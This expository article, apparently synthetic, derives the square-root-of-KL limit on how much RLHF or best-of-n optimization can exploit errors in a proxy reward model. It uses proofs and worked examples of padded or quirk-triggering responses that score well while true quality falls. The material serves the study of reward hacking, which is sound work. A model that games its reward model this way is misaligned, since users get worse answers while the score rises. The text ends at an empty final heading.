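# The square-root-of-KL limit on exploiting a proxy reward whose error is bounded or sub-Gaussian

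## Proxy rewards, their errors and the distance a policy moves

The square-root-of-KL limit is a theorem in probability that bounds how much a language model can gain from errors in the score it is trained to maximize. Developers often tune a model by having it write responses, scoring them with a second model, and adjusting the first model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score only approximates what the developers want, so some responses score well because they are good and others because the second model overrates them. Training makes both kinds more likely. If large scoring errors are rare enough among the responses the model wrote before training, training can raise the average error by an amount that grows no faster than the square root of the distance it has moved the model.

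### Models as distributions over responses

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, including a special one that ends the text. The probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities assigned to its tokens, including the end token. For a given prompt, a language model is therefore a probability distribution over all finite strings, which is the definition used in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025). In reinforcement learning, a policy assigns probabilities to actions, and here each action is a whole response. The reference policy, π₀, is the model before the optimization in question, and π is the trained policy.

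In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training then pushes the language model toward responses that the reward model rates highly. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this as a one-step problem: a prompt comes from a dataset, the policy produces a complete response y, and the reward model returns a single number for all of it. That number is the proxy reward, U(y). The usual objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

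maximize E_π[U] − β · KL(π‖π₀)

E_π is the average over responses drawn from π. KL(π‖π₀), defined below, measures how far π has moved from π₀. A larger coefficient β keeps the policy closer to π₀. The objective's exact solution multiplies each response's probability under π₀ by exp(U(y)/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If one response scores β points more than another, its odds against the other rise by a factor of e, about 2.7. Real training runs only approximate this solution.

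Best-of-n selection has a similar effect without any training. It draws n responses from the reference policy, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The kept response follows a new distribution, so best-of-n is also a policy, and the theorem covers it.

### Splitting the gain

Let V(y) be the true reward, the value that the proxy is meant to measure. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write

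U = V + X

where X is the proxy error. The equation assumes nothing about the scorer, since X is just whatever remains after subtracting V from U. Lambert's examples of responses with a large positive X are verbose, confident-sounding answers that help nobody, and repeated rare tokens that happen to set off a quirk in the reward model.

What matters for training is how the average error changes. The exploited error is the average proxy error under the trained policy minus the average under the reference policy, E_π[X] − E_π₀[X]. Because averages add,

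gain in proxy reward = gain in true reward + exploited error

An upper limit on the exploited error therefore gives a lower limit on the true gain, even if we don't know which responses the proxy scores too highly. For example, if the proxy reward rose by 5 points and a theorem guarantees that the exploited error is at most 2, the true reward rose by at least 3.

A constant error does not change the average error during training. A reward model that overrates every response by 10 points has an average error of 10 both before and after. This is convenient because a reward model trained on comparisons learns only the differences between responses to the same prompt, so its zero point is arbitrary. The constant can also vary from prompt to prompt, since training does not change the distribution of prompts.

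Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, a plain answer and a padded one. The reference policy gives the plain answer 80% of the time. The scorer rates the padded answer higher, and after training the policy gives each answer half the time.

| | Plain answer | Padded answer | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward U | 2 | 4 | 2.4 | 3.0 | +0.6 |
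| True reward V | 2 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.5 | −0.3 |
| Proxy error X | 0 | 3 | 0.6 | 1.5 | +0.9 |

The proxy reward rose by 0.6 while the quality of the responses fell by 0.3, and the difference between these changes is the exploited error of 0.9. A developer who tracks only the proxy sees just the 0.6 gain in the first row.

### How far the policy has moved

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of the trained policy from the reference policy is

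D = KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/π₀(y))

with the sum running over all responses. Take a response from the trained policy, ask how many times more likely it has become, take the logarithm, and average. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. In the example, D is 0.5 · log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.2), or about 0.223 nats. The first term is negative, because the plain answer has become less likely. Single log ratios can have either sign, as Amini and colleagues point out, although the exact average is never below zero.

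If a policy always gives the same response, its KL divergence from the original policy is the logarithm of one over that response's original probability. For a one-in-a-million response, that is 13.8 nats.

D depends on the order of the two policies, even though people call it a distance. Swapping the policies in the example changes the answer to 0.193. The order used here, which averages over the trained policy's responses, gives what Lambert calls the reverse KL, the standard penalty in RLHF. This penalty is heavy for putting probability on responses that were very unlikely under the reference policy, and infinite if the reference policy gave them zero probability.

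For best-of-n there is a formula. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proves that the divergence is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

which extends an earlier result of Beirami and colleagues for finite sets of responses and rewards without ties. The idea is to forget the scores and look at ranks. If the scores vary continuously, a random response's percentile among the reference policy's responses is uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the reward model. The highest of n such percentiles has density n·uⁿ⁻¹ at u, and the divergence of that density from the uniform one is exactly the expression above. Picking the best of 16 responses moves the policy by at most 1.84 nats, and the best of 1,000 by at most 5.91. The growth is logarithmic, so a great deal of sampling buys little divergence.

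A trained model has no such formula, but its divergence breaks up token by token. The chain rule for KL divergence is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σₜ E_π[ KL(π(·|y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ π₀(·|y₁…yₜ₋₁)) ]

The KL divergence between the two models' distributions over responses is the sum, over token positions, of the divergence between their next-token distributions given the text so far, averaged over texts that the trained policy writes. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) contains a short proof. The probability of a response is a product of next-token probabilities, so the log ratio for the response is a sum of next-token log ratios. The t-th term depends only on the first t tokens, so later tokens average out, leaving the expected divergence at position t. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) gives the same identity for responses of random length.

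A model that shifts by 0.02 nats per token has therefore moved 10 nats over a response of 500 tokens. The theorem uses the total for the whole response because the reward model scores the whole response. Using a per-token average instead gives a limit that is far too small. Amini and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, GPT-2, to write positive film reviews and estimated a whole-response divergence of 6.76.

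### Bounded, sub-Gaussian and heavy-tailed errors

The theorem also needs an assumption about how X is distributed when responses come from π₀, because divergence alone does not limit the exploited error. A policy can stay close to π₀ and still exploit very large errors if π₀ gives them enough probability.

The simplest assumption is that X is bounded, meaning it stays within an interval of width B for every possible response. In the example, B is 3.

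A weaker assumption is that X is sub-Gaussian, meaning roughly that large errors are at least as rare as they would be under a normal distribution. The exact definition uses the log moment-generating function,

ψ(λ) = log E_π₀[exp(λ(X − E_π₀[X]))]

which weights large deviations from the mean more and more heavily as λ grows. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, ψ(λ) equals λ²σ²/2. An error is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if ψ(λ) ≤ λ²σ²/2 for every λ, positive or negative, and the sub-Gaussian parameter is the smallest σ for which this holds. It follows that the chance of an error more than t above the mean is at most exp(−t²/(2σ²)). At five σ that is under four in a million.

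Bounded errors are always sub-Gaussian, with σ at most half the width of the interval. Xu and Raginsky (2017) note this for bounded losses in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*. The parameter σ is never smaller than the standard deviation, and it can be much larger. In the two-response example, the standard deviation of X is 1.2, σ is about 1.40, and half the width is 1.5.

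Heavy-tailed errors are at the other extreme. Kwa and colleagues use the standard definition, in which X is heavy-tailed if, for every λ > 0, exp(λx) · P(X > x) goes to infinity as x grows. This means the probability of a huge error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. They prove that one can change a heavy-tailed starting distribution to have an arbitrarily high average with arbitrarily small divergence, and they extend the result to language-model policies. They choose a very high threshold t and raise the probability of exceeding it to c/t. This raises the average by at least about c, and the divergence needed goes to zero as t increases.

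Even when the error X has a finite standard deviation, a small divergence can produce a large increase in the average error. For example, if X exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1, its standard deviation is about 0.87. Raising the probability of an error above 10,000 from one in a trillion to one in a thousand increases the average error by about 15 points, with a divergence of 0.02 nats. Raising the probability of an error above a million to one in a hundred thousand produces the same increase with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats.

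Errors with exponential tails fall between sub-Gaussian and heavy-tailed errors, and for a class of them Mroueh gives a weaker limit that adds a term proportional to D itself. Kwa and colleagues observe that a model with a finite context window accepts only finitely many inputs, so its rewards have a maximum and cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. However, a distribution can follow a heavy-tailed curve out to values so extreme that the maximum makes no practical difference.

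### The limit and its history

The square-root limit is this: if the proxy error is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ under the reference policy, then for every trained policy

E_π[X] − E_π₀[X] ≤ σ√(2D)

In the example, with σ = 1.40 and D = 0.223, the right-hand side is 0.93, just above the exploited error of 0.9. Using the standard deviation of 1.2 in place of σ would lower the right-hand side to 0.80, and the inequality would be false. The guaranteed gain in true reward is the gain in proxy reward minus σ√(2D), which is 0.6 − 0.93 = −0.33. The true reward changed by −0.3, so the guarantee is correct, but because it is negative, it does not show that training improved the true reward.

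The inequality is much older than language models. According to Gozlan and Léonard's *Transport Inequalities. A Survey* (2010), probabilists knew by the end of the 1960s that the probability of any event can differ between two distributions by at most √(D/2). This is the square-root limit for an error that is either 0 or 1, with σ = 1/2. In 1986 Katalin Marton, while working on information theory, connected inequalities of this type with the tendency of well-behaved functions to stay near their averages. Analysts and probabilists did not notice for ten years, until several papers appeared in 1996.

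Inequalities of this kind are called transportation inequalities because they bound the mass times distance needed to move probability from one distribution to another by a function of the divergence between them. Bobkov and Götze first proved that the square-root form holds exactly when every function of slope at most one is sub-Gaussian with a common parameter, according to *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* (2012). The version needed here, for a single random variable, is a corollary in Esposito and Gastpar's *From Generalisation Error to Transportation-cost Inequalities and Back* (2022).

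Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, then derived the same inequality for a statistical problem that closely resembles reward exploitation, in which an analyst computes many estimates and chooses one to report after seeing the results. Someone who correlates 2,000 genes with weight loss and reports the strongest correlation will probably report an exaggerated one, because estimates inflated by noise are more likely to be chosen. Russo and Zou prove that the average exaggeration is at most σ√(2I), where I is the mutual information between the noisy estimates and the choice of which to report. Mutual information is a KL divergence between the joint distribution of two quantities and the distribution they would have if they were independent. If all 2,000 estimates were independent normal noise, I would be log 2,000 and the limit would be about 3.9σ. The limit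 is nearly exact for the maximum of many normal variables.

Xu and Raginsky extended this to machine learning, where the selected object is a trained model and the exaggeration is the gap between its error on the training data and its error on new data. They too start from the identity that error on new data equals error on the training data plus this gap.

Mroueh brought the inequality to language-model rewards in 2024, and Mroueh and Nitsure presented the work under the same title at ICLR 2026. The work started from a pattern in several groups' experiments, where the reward had risen roughly with the square root of the divergence under both reinforcement learning and best-of-n. The explanation is that if the reward is sub-Gaussian under the reference policy, no policy can gain more than σ√(2D), however it is trained.

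That result limits how much the proxy reward U can increase, which is something the developer wants. Mroueh also gives upper limits on how much the true reward V can improve. The same theorem, with the same proof, can be applied to the error X, where it acts as a safeguard because it limits the part of the gain that nobody wants. Applying it to X is harder in practice, because anyone with a reward model can sample U and look at its distribution, while measuring X requires knowing the true reward. Kwa and colleagues take a light-tailed U as strong evidence of a light-tailed X. They concede that V and X could both be heavy-tailed and cancel out in the sum, but they think this is unlikely in practice.

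## Proof of the limit for sub-Gaussian error

The proof uses some elementary calculus and the fact that KL divergence is never negative. That fact takes one line to check. Since log t is at most t − 1 for every positive t, any two policies π and ρ satisfy

−KL(π‖ρ) = E_π[log(ρ/π)] ≤ E_π[ρ/π] − 1 ≤ 0

If D is infinite, so is the limit, and there is nothing to prove. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) points out that training with a KL penalty would never produce such a policy.

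### The Donsker–Varadhan inequality

Take any function f that assigns a number to each response. Multiply each response's probability under the reference policy by exp(f(y)), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one:

π_f(y) = π₀(y) · exp(f(y)) / E_π₀[exp(f)]

This operation is called exponential tilting. The exact solution of the RLHF objective is a tilt with f = U/β. The proof uses π_f only for comparison and does not require training it.

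The log ratio of π to π_f is log(π/π₀) − f + log E_π₀[exp(f)]. Averaging it over responses from the trained policy gives

KL(π‖π_f) = D − E_π[f] + log E_π₀[exp(f)]

The left side is at least zero, so

E_π[f] ≤ D + log E_π₀[exp(f)]

Donsker and Varadhan published this relation in 1975, and *Comparing Comparators in Generalization Bounds* (2023) calls it a cornerstone of information-theoretic analysis. It is useful because the last term depends only on the reference policy, so the training enters only through D.

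The inequality holds for every f, so let f be λ(X − E_π₀[X]) for some positive number λ. The average of f under π is then λ times the exploited error, and the last term is the log moment-generating function ψ(λ):

λ · (exploited error) ≤ D + ψ(λ)

Nothing so far depends on the tails of the error, although the inequality is empty wherever ψ(λ) is infinite.

### Choosing λ

For a sub-Gaussian error, ψ(λ) is at most λ²σ²/2. Substituting this and dividing by λ gives

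exploited error ≤ D/λ + λσ²/2

The left side does not involve λ, so we can pick whichever λ makes the right side smallest. The first term is large when λ is small, and the second is large when λ is large. The derivative, −D/λ² + σ²/2, is zero at λ = √(2D)/σ. There each term equals σ√(D/2), and they add up to

σ√(2D)

which is the limit. If D is zero, the two policies are identical and both sides are zero.

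For example, if σ = 1 and D = 8, the best λ is 4, each term is 2, and the limit is 4. Using λ = 2 or λ = 8 gives a limit of 5, so missing the best λ by a factor of two raises the limit by 25%.

Xu and Raginsky finish the proof another way. If Δ is the exploited error, then D − λΔ + λ²σ²/2 ≥ 0 for every λ, positive or negative. The left side is quadratic in λ, so its discriminant cannot be positive, which means Δ² ≤ 2σ²D. This version also shows that the average error cannot fall by more than σ√(2D).

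A fixed λ can be useful too. Setting λ = 1/β, where β is the KL penalty coefficient, and moving the penalty to the left gives

exploited error − βD ≤ σ²/(2β)

With σ = 1 and β = 0.1, no policy can gain more than 5 points from errors after subtracting the penalty. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* uses the corresponding inequality for rewards to choose the largest penalty coefficient its search needs to consider. If the reference policy's average reward μ is negative, no policy can make the penalized objective positive once β exceeds σ²/(2|μ|).

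### Only the upper tail matters

The first version of the proof used only positive values of λ. For those values, exp(λ(X − E_π₀[X])) is large when the proxy overrates a response and close to zero when the proxy badly underrates one. Occasional very low scores for good answers, perhaps because of a formatting glitch, therefore barely weaken the guarantee. If the error has a maximum and a finite variance, some finite σ works for all positive λ, however long the lower tail is. *Continuity of Generalized Entropy and Statistical Learning* (2020) uses separate functions for the two tails in a more general version of the inequality.

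σ can also be smaller if the sub-Gaussian bound only has to hold for the upper tail, where λ is positive. In the earlier example, the plain answer has error 0 and the padded answer has error 3. If the reference policy instead writes the padded answer 80% of the time, the ordinary sub-Gaussian parameter is still 1.40, because swapping the two probabilities only reflects the distribution. For positive λ alone, the standard deviation of 1.2 is enough. Training the model to always write the padded answer raises the average error by 0.6, from 2.4 to 3, at a divergence of log(1/0.8), or 0.223 nats. The one-sided limit on this increase is 0.80, and the ordinary limit is 0.93.

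Exchanging the roles of the two policies gives a second limit, σ_π√(2·KL(π₀‖π)), where σ_π is the sub-Gaussian parameter of the error under the trained policy. Mroueh takes the smaller of the two. The second limit could help a developer who finds it easier to check errors in the trained model's responses, but it uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction from the one RLHF penalizes, and it depends on the lower tail of the error under π. In the original two-answer example, where the padded answer goes from 20% to 50%, the two limits are 0.931 and 0.932.

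### An example with three errors

Suppose the error under the reference policy is −1, 0 or +1, with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. Its mean is 0 and its variance is ½. The average of exp(λX) is ½ + ½·cosh λ, which equals cosh²(λ/2), where cosh u is the average of exp(u) and exp(−u). Since log cosh u is never more than u²/2,

ψ(λ) = 2 · log cosh(λ/2) ≤ λ²/4

This is the sub-Gaussian condition with σ² = ½. No smaller σ² satisfies it, because ψ(λ) is close to λ²/2 times the variance when λ is near zero. *On strict sub-Gaussianity, optimal proxy variance and symmetry for bounded random variables* (2019) states that σ² is at least the variance for every sub-Gaussian variable.

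With σ² = ½, the limit is simply √D. The table compares it with the exploited error of four possible trained policies.

| Probabilities of −1, 0, +1 after training | D in nats | Exploited error | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.280 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 0.0625, 0.375, 0.5625 | 0.262 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1.386 | 1.00 | 1.18 |

In the second row, D is 0.1·log 0.4 + 0.3·log 0.6 + 0.6·log 2.4. The policy in the third row is an exponential tilt of the reference policy, with λ = log 3, and it gains the same 0.50 with the smallest divergence possible. So part of the slack in the second row comes from an inefficient choice of policy, which appears in the proof as the discarded term KL(π‖π_f). The slack left in the third row comes from replacing ψ(λ) by λ²σ²/2.

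Here σ² equals the variance because the extreme errors are fairly common. *Optimal sub-Gaussian variance proxy for 3-mass distributions* (2025) considers errors of −a, 0 and a, with the two outer values equally likely, and proves that σ² equals the variance when each outer value has probability at least 1/6. When they are rarer, σ² exceeds the variance. If each has probability 0.01 and a is 1, the standard deviation is 0.14 but σ is 0.33.

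*Concentration of Measure Inequalities and Their Communication and Information-Theoretic Applications* (Raginsky and Sason, 2015) gives a formula that helps explain the difference. The second derivative of ψ at λ is the variance of the error under the tilted policy. A tilt that raises the probability of the rare +1 error to about one half raises the variance from 0.02 to about 0.25. The value of σ has to allow for this increase as optimization makes rare errors common, and the standard deviation under the reference policy does not reflect it. For example, raising the probability of +1 from 0.01 to 0.5 and shrinking the other two probabilities in proportion gives a mean error of 0.495 at a KL divergence of 1.61 nats, where the limit is 0.59. With the standard deviation in place of σ, the limit would be 0.25, about half the error the policy actually reaches.

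### Normal errors meet the limit exactly

Suppose the error is normally distributed under the reference policy, with standard deviation σ. Then ψ(λ) equals λ²σ²/2, so the second step of the proof loses nothing. The first step loses nothing either if the trained policy is the tilt itself. Multiplying a normal density by exp(λx) and rescaling moves its mean up by λσ² and leaves its standard deviation unchanged. The divergence of a tilted distribution from the original is λψ′(λ) − ψ(λ), another formula that Raginsky and Sason derive, and here it comes to λ²σ²/2. Hence

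σ√(2D) = σ · λσ = λσ²

which is exactly the increase in the average error. Raising the average error by three standard deviations takes 4.5 nats, and the limit at 4.5 nats is 3σ. Nobody can replace √2 by a smaller constant knowing only σ and D. A language model with finitely many possible responses can only approximate a normal distribution, but it can come as close to the limit as the approximation allows. Gozlan and Léonard use the same shifted normal distribution to show that Talagrand's inequality, a stronger relative that bounds the average squared distance moved, is also exact.

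The exploited error reaches the limit, though, only when training selects for the error X alone. Real training maximizes U = V + X, so some of the divergence goes into improving V. Suppose V and X are independent and normal under the reference policy, each with standard deviation 1. The best policy for U at a divergence of 2 nats gains 2.83 points of proxy reward, half from true reward and half from error. The exploited error is therefore 1.41, below the limit of 2. Subtracting the limit from the proxy gain guarantees a true gain of at least 0.83, while the actual true gain is 1.41. The guarantee is lower because it must also hold for policies that increase only the error.

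### Why the sub-Gaussian condition is necessary

The Donsker–Varadhan inequality becomes an equality when π = π_f. Read the other way round, it therefore gives a formula for the log moment-generating function:

ψ(λ) = sup over π of { λ · (exploited error of π) − KL(π‖π₀) }

where sup means the smallest number that no policy exceeds. *Comparing Comparators in Generalization Bounds* states the relation in this dual form. Now suppose that the exploited error is at most σ√(2D) for every policy. Then ψ(λ), for positive λ, is at most the largest value of λσ√(2D) − D over all D. That maximum occurs at D = λ²σ²/2 and equals λ²σ²/2, which is the sub-Gaussian condition again. For negative λ the argument is the same with the sign of the error reversed.

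For a single error function X, two statements are therefore equivalent:

- X is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ under π₀.
- For every policy π, the average error under π differs from the average under π₀ by at most σ√(2·KL(π‖π₀)), in either direction.

This is the one-function form of Bobkov and Götze's theorem. Mroueh quotes a one-sided version from a textbook by Boucheron, Lugosi and Massart. In that version, a bound on ψ for positive λ corresponds to a bound on how far the average can rise.

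So the bound cannot hold for every policy under a weaker assumption. If the error's upper tail is heavier than sub-Gaussian, some policy exceeds σ√(2D) no matter how large σ is. A particular training run might still stay below the bound, since training reaches only a few of the possible policies, but measuring D alone could not establish that it did.

### Wasserstein distance and Lipschitz errors

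The other form of Bobkov and Götze's theorem covers a family of error functions at once, which helps when we don't know X exactly but have reason to think it varies smoothly between similar responses. This form uses a distance d(y, y′) between responses. A function is L-Lipschitz if its values at any two responses differ by at most L times the distance between them.

The Wasserstein distance W₁ measures how far apart two policies are in terms of d. Raginsky and Sason explain it with two piles of sand of equal mass. W₁ is the smallest total distance the grains must travel to reshape one pile into the other. For policies, the sand is probability and the locations are responses. If probability moves only from the original responses to their near neighbours, W₁ is small even if the KL divergence is large.

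In these terms, the theorem is that two statements are equivalent:

- Every 1-Lipschitz function of a response from π₀ is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ.
- W₁(π, π₀) ≤ σ√(2·KL(π‖π₀)) for every policy π.

The proof in *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* uses the Kantorovich–Rubinstein formula, which says that W₁ is the largest difference between the two policies' averages of any 1-Lipschitz function. The proof applies the one-function result to each of those functions and takes the largest difference, which gives the theorem. Gozlan and Léonard generalize the theorem to limits with shapes other than a square root. *Measure concentration and the weak Pinsker property* (2017) explains that if d is 1 for any two different responses, the theorem connects Hoeffding's lemma and Pinsker's inequality, two classical results about bounded variables.

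One natural distance between text responses of equal length is the number of token positions at which they differ. An error is then L-Lipschitz if changing one token never changes the error by more than L. If the tokens were independent, such an error would be sub-Gaussian with σ at most L√n/2 for responses of n tokens, by a result that Raginsky and Sason derive from the theorem. With 500 tokens and L = 0.1, σ would be at most 1.12. If we knew only that the error's range was at most 50 points, σ could be as large as 25.

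The tokens of a sensible sentence are far from independent. Suppose the reference policy chooses at random between two fixed answers that differ at every position, and each difference adds 0.1 to the error. The error then takes two values 50 points apart, and σ really is 25. Gozlan and Léonard point to versions for Markov chains and other dependent sequences, but their conditions are hard to check for a language model because its tokens can depend on others far away.

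The smoothness assumption is doubtful too. Inserting "not" into a medical answer, or changing one digit of a dose, can sharply lower the true reward while barely changing the proxy. The error then jumps with a single token, and L must be large enough to cover that jump. The one-function form needs no distance between responses, and it is the form that matters for a particular proxy.

### Many prompts

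So far there has been one prompt. With many, let σ(x) be the sub-Gaussian parameter of the error for prompt x, and D(x) the divergence of the trained policy from the reference policy on that prompt. The limit holds for each prompt separately, so the average exploited error is at most the average of σ(x)√(2D(x)). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. Therefore

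average exploited error ≤ √( 2 · E[σ(x)²] · E[D(x)] )

The limit needs only the average divergence, which is what developers usually estimate. But the average of σ(x)² gives extra weight to prompts on which the scorer is erratic.

Suppose half of all prompts have σ = 1 and the rest have σ = 3. If the policy's KL divergence is 1 nat on every prompt, the separate limits average 2.83, and the combined formula gives 3.16. When the errors are normal, a policy can reach the combined figure with the same average divergence by moving 0.2 nats on the first group and 1.8 on the second. Training on the error with a single KL penalty coefficient would produce this allocation, because it tilts every prompt's responses by the same λ, which makes D(x) proportional to σ(x)². Putting the average σ of 2 into the formula would give 2.83, which is too low.

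Mroueh averages earlier, before choosing λ, and assumes the same σ for all prompts. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) instead treats the prompt and response together as one random object, for errors that lie within a fixed interval. Training does not change the distribution of prompts, so the divergence between the two joint distributions is the average of D(x).

Working prompt by prompt can give a much smaller limit than the joint method. Suppose half the prompts are coding questions, and a reward model overrates every answer to them by 10 points but makes no other errors. The error is constant within each prompt, so σ(x) is zero. Across all prompts, the error is 0 or 10 with equal probability, so the joint σ is 5. Subtracting each prompt's average error first makes the joint σ zero too.

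The joint argument also applies to any method of optimization. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* compares changing a model's weights, selecting among its outputs and rewriting its instructions, and the same limit covers all three as long as D measures the change in the outputs. The number of edits to an instruction is not a substitute for D, because changing one word can make a model answer in a different language, and the divergence would then be very large.

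### What a heavier tail costs

For errors with roughly exponential upper tails, the weaker limit rests on a condition called sub-gamma. An error is sub-gamma, with variance factor σ² and scale c, if

ψ(λ) ≤ λ²σ²/(2(1 − cλ)) for every λ between 0 and 1/c

Here σ² is no longer the sub-Gaussian parameter squared, since an exponential tail has none. When c is zero, the condition reduces to the upper half of the sub-Gaussian one. Proposition 3 in Mroueh gives the resulting limit:

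exploited error ≤ σ√(2D) + cD

The proof is the same up to the choice of λ. The quantity to minimize is now D/λ + λσ²/(2(1 − cλ)), and the best choice is λ = √(2D)/(σ + c√(2D)). The first term then equals σ√(D/2) + cD and the second equals σ√(D/2). The extra cD appears because λ must now stay below 1/c, which makes D/λ greater than cD.

The scale c is in reward points per nat. The two parts of the limit are equal at D = 2σ²/c², and well beyond that point, doubling the divergence nearly doubles the limit. With σ = 1 and c = 0.5, the two parts are equal at 8 nats, where the limit is 8 points, compared with 4 for a sub-Gaussian error.

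Policies can gain most of the extra amount that the sub-gamma limit allows. An exponentially distributed error with mean 1 has a standard deviation of 1 and meets the sub-gamma condition with σ = c = 1. Tilting the distribution until its mean is 11 raises the mean error by 10, at a divergence of 10 − log 11, or 7.6 nats. The sub-gamma limit at that divergence is 11.5, while σ√(2D) alone is 3.9.

Mroueh regards a sub-gamma tail in the reward under the reference policy as an opportunity, because it raises the limit on how much training can increase the reward. The same tail in the error raises the limit on exploitation. For heavy-tailed errors, ψ(λ) is infinite at every positive λ, so no choice of λ gives a limit.

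## The limit when the error is bounded

Some proxy errors cannot exceed a known size. If a program marks answers 0 or 1, and the correct mark is also 0 or 1, the error is always −1, 0 or +1. When the error on a prompt lies in an interval of width B, its sub-Gaussian parameter σ is at most B/2, and the square-root limit becomes

exploited error ≤ B√(D/2)

A developer can use this form without knowing how often errors of each size occur, but needs to know the range of the error, not just the range of the proxy. If U and V both lie between 0 and R, the error lies between −R and R, so B is 2R. If V can be arbitrarily low, the error can be arbitrarily large even when U is bounded.

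### Hoeffding's lemma

The bound σ ≤ B/2 is Hoeffding's lemma. Every value in an interval of width B is within B/2 of the midpoint, so the average squared distance from the midpoint is at most B²/4. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and no other point gives a smaller average, so the variance is also at most B²/4.

This remains true after exponential tilting, which changes the probabilities of responses but not their errors. Since ψ″(λ) is the variance of the error under the tilted policy, it is at most B²/4 for every λ. Both ψ and its first derivative are zero at λ = 0, because ψ uses the error minus its mean. Integrating twice from zero gives

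ψ(λ) ≤ λ²B²/8

which is the sub-Gaussian condition with σ = B/2. An error that takes each end of the interval half the time has a variance of exactly B²/4, so the range alone cannot justify a smaller σ.

Berend and Kontorovich (2012), in *On the Concentration of the Missing Mass*, describe a standard version of the proof that first replaces the error with one that has the same mean but takes only the two end values. Because the exponential function is convex, this replacement never decreases the average of exp(λX), so the two-valued error is the worst case among all errors with a given range and mean.

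A bounded error also makes it easier to use the version of the limit with the two policies exchanged. The errors lie in the same interval under both policies, so σ is at most B/2 under either one, and KL(π₀‖π) can replace D whenever it is smaller.

### The same limit from Pinsker's inequality

Many papers on language-model training derive this limit using the total variation distance, TV(π, π₀), which is the largest difference between the probabilities that π and π₀ give to the same set of responses. The difference is largest for the set of all responses that training made more likely.

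Since a constant error has no effect on the exploited error, we can suppose that the error lies between 0 and B. The exploited error is the sum of (π(y) − π₀(y)) · X(y) over all responses. The sum is largest if X equals B wherever the probability rose and 0 wherever it fell, and then it is B · TV. Hence

exploited error ≤ B · TV(π, π₀)

Pinsker's inequality states that TV is at most √(D/2), which gives B√(D/2) again.

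To prove Pinsker's inequality, let A be the set of responses that became more likely, with probability q before training and p after it. Now ignore everything about a response except whether it belongs to A. Discarding information cannot increase a KL divergence, so D is at least the binary divergence

kl(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

*Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) uses this reduction to two outcomes to prove several inequalities of the same kind. *KL Before and After Mixing* (2026) does the remaining calculus in one line. As a function of p, the binary divergence kl(p, q) has zero value and zero slope at p = q, and its second derivative, 1/(p(1 − p)), is at least 4. Integrating twice gives kl(p, q) ≥ 2(p − q)². Since p − q is the total variation distance, TV² ≤ D/2.

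The two routes agree because both use the bound of ¼ on the variance u(1 − u) of an error that is 1 with probability u and otherwise 0. Hoeffding's lemma uses this bound directly, and Pinsker's inequality uses the equivalent bound 1/(u(1 − u)) ≥ 4. By the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, the smallest divergence that raises the probability from q to p is the maximum of λ(p − q) − ψ(λ) over λ. Functions related this way have reciprocal second derivatives at matching points, so an upper bound of ¼ on the second derivative of ψ gives a lower bound of 4 on the second derivative of the divergence with respect to p.

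Published versions of the limit sometimes differ by a factor of two. Mroueh states it for a bounded reward r as ‖r‖√(2D), where ‖r‖ is the largest absolute value of r. For rewards between −M and M, B is 2M, so this equals B√(D/2). For rewards between 0 and R, Mroueh's form gives R√(2D), which is twice R√(D/2). Subtracting R/2 from every reward removes the extra factor because it halves the largest absolute value, and it doesn't affect comparisons between policies.

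### When the limit becomes vacuous

An average error cannot rise above the top of its range. Let h be the distance from the reference policy's average error to that maximum. The limit B√(D/2) reaches h when

D = 2(h/B)²

and from there on it allows everything that was possible anyway. If errors start near the bottom of the range, h is close to B and the limit becomes vacuous at 2 nats. If they start in the middle, it does so at 0.5 nats. A scorer that overrates and underrates responses equally, with errors between −R and R, starts in the middle.

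Best-of-n selection passes these points quickly. With continuous scores, the divergence exceeds 0.5 nats at n = 4 and 2 nats at n = 20. Here one can avoid the divergence altogether, because Mroueh also bounds the total variation distance of best-of-n directly, by

n^(−1/(n−1)) − n^(−n/(n−1))

For n = 20 this is 0.81, so the exploited error is at most 81% of B, while the square-root limit is slightly above B.

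For other policies, keeping the binary divergence gives a better limit than replacing it by a square. Suppose the average error is a fraction q of the way up its range before training and a fraction p after it. If we toss a coin for each response, with the probability of heads equal to the error's fractional position in the range, then the overall probability of heads is q under the reference policy and p under the trained one, so kl(p, q) ≤ D. The largest p that satisfies this inequality is the exact limit given only D, B and q, because errors that take only the lowest and highest values in the range can reach it. The limit becomes vacuous only at D = log(1/q), the divergence needed to make such an error always take its highest value.

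*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) compares the corresponding bounds for averages of random samples. Applying Pinsker's inequality to the binary-divergence bound gives exactly Hoeffding's inequality. This loosens the bound most for averages near zero, because Pinsker's inequality replaces the second derivative of the binary divergence, 1/(u(1 − u)), with 4 everywhere. At u = 0.001, the second derivative is about 1,000.

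### The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality

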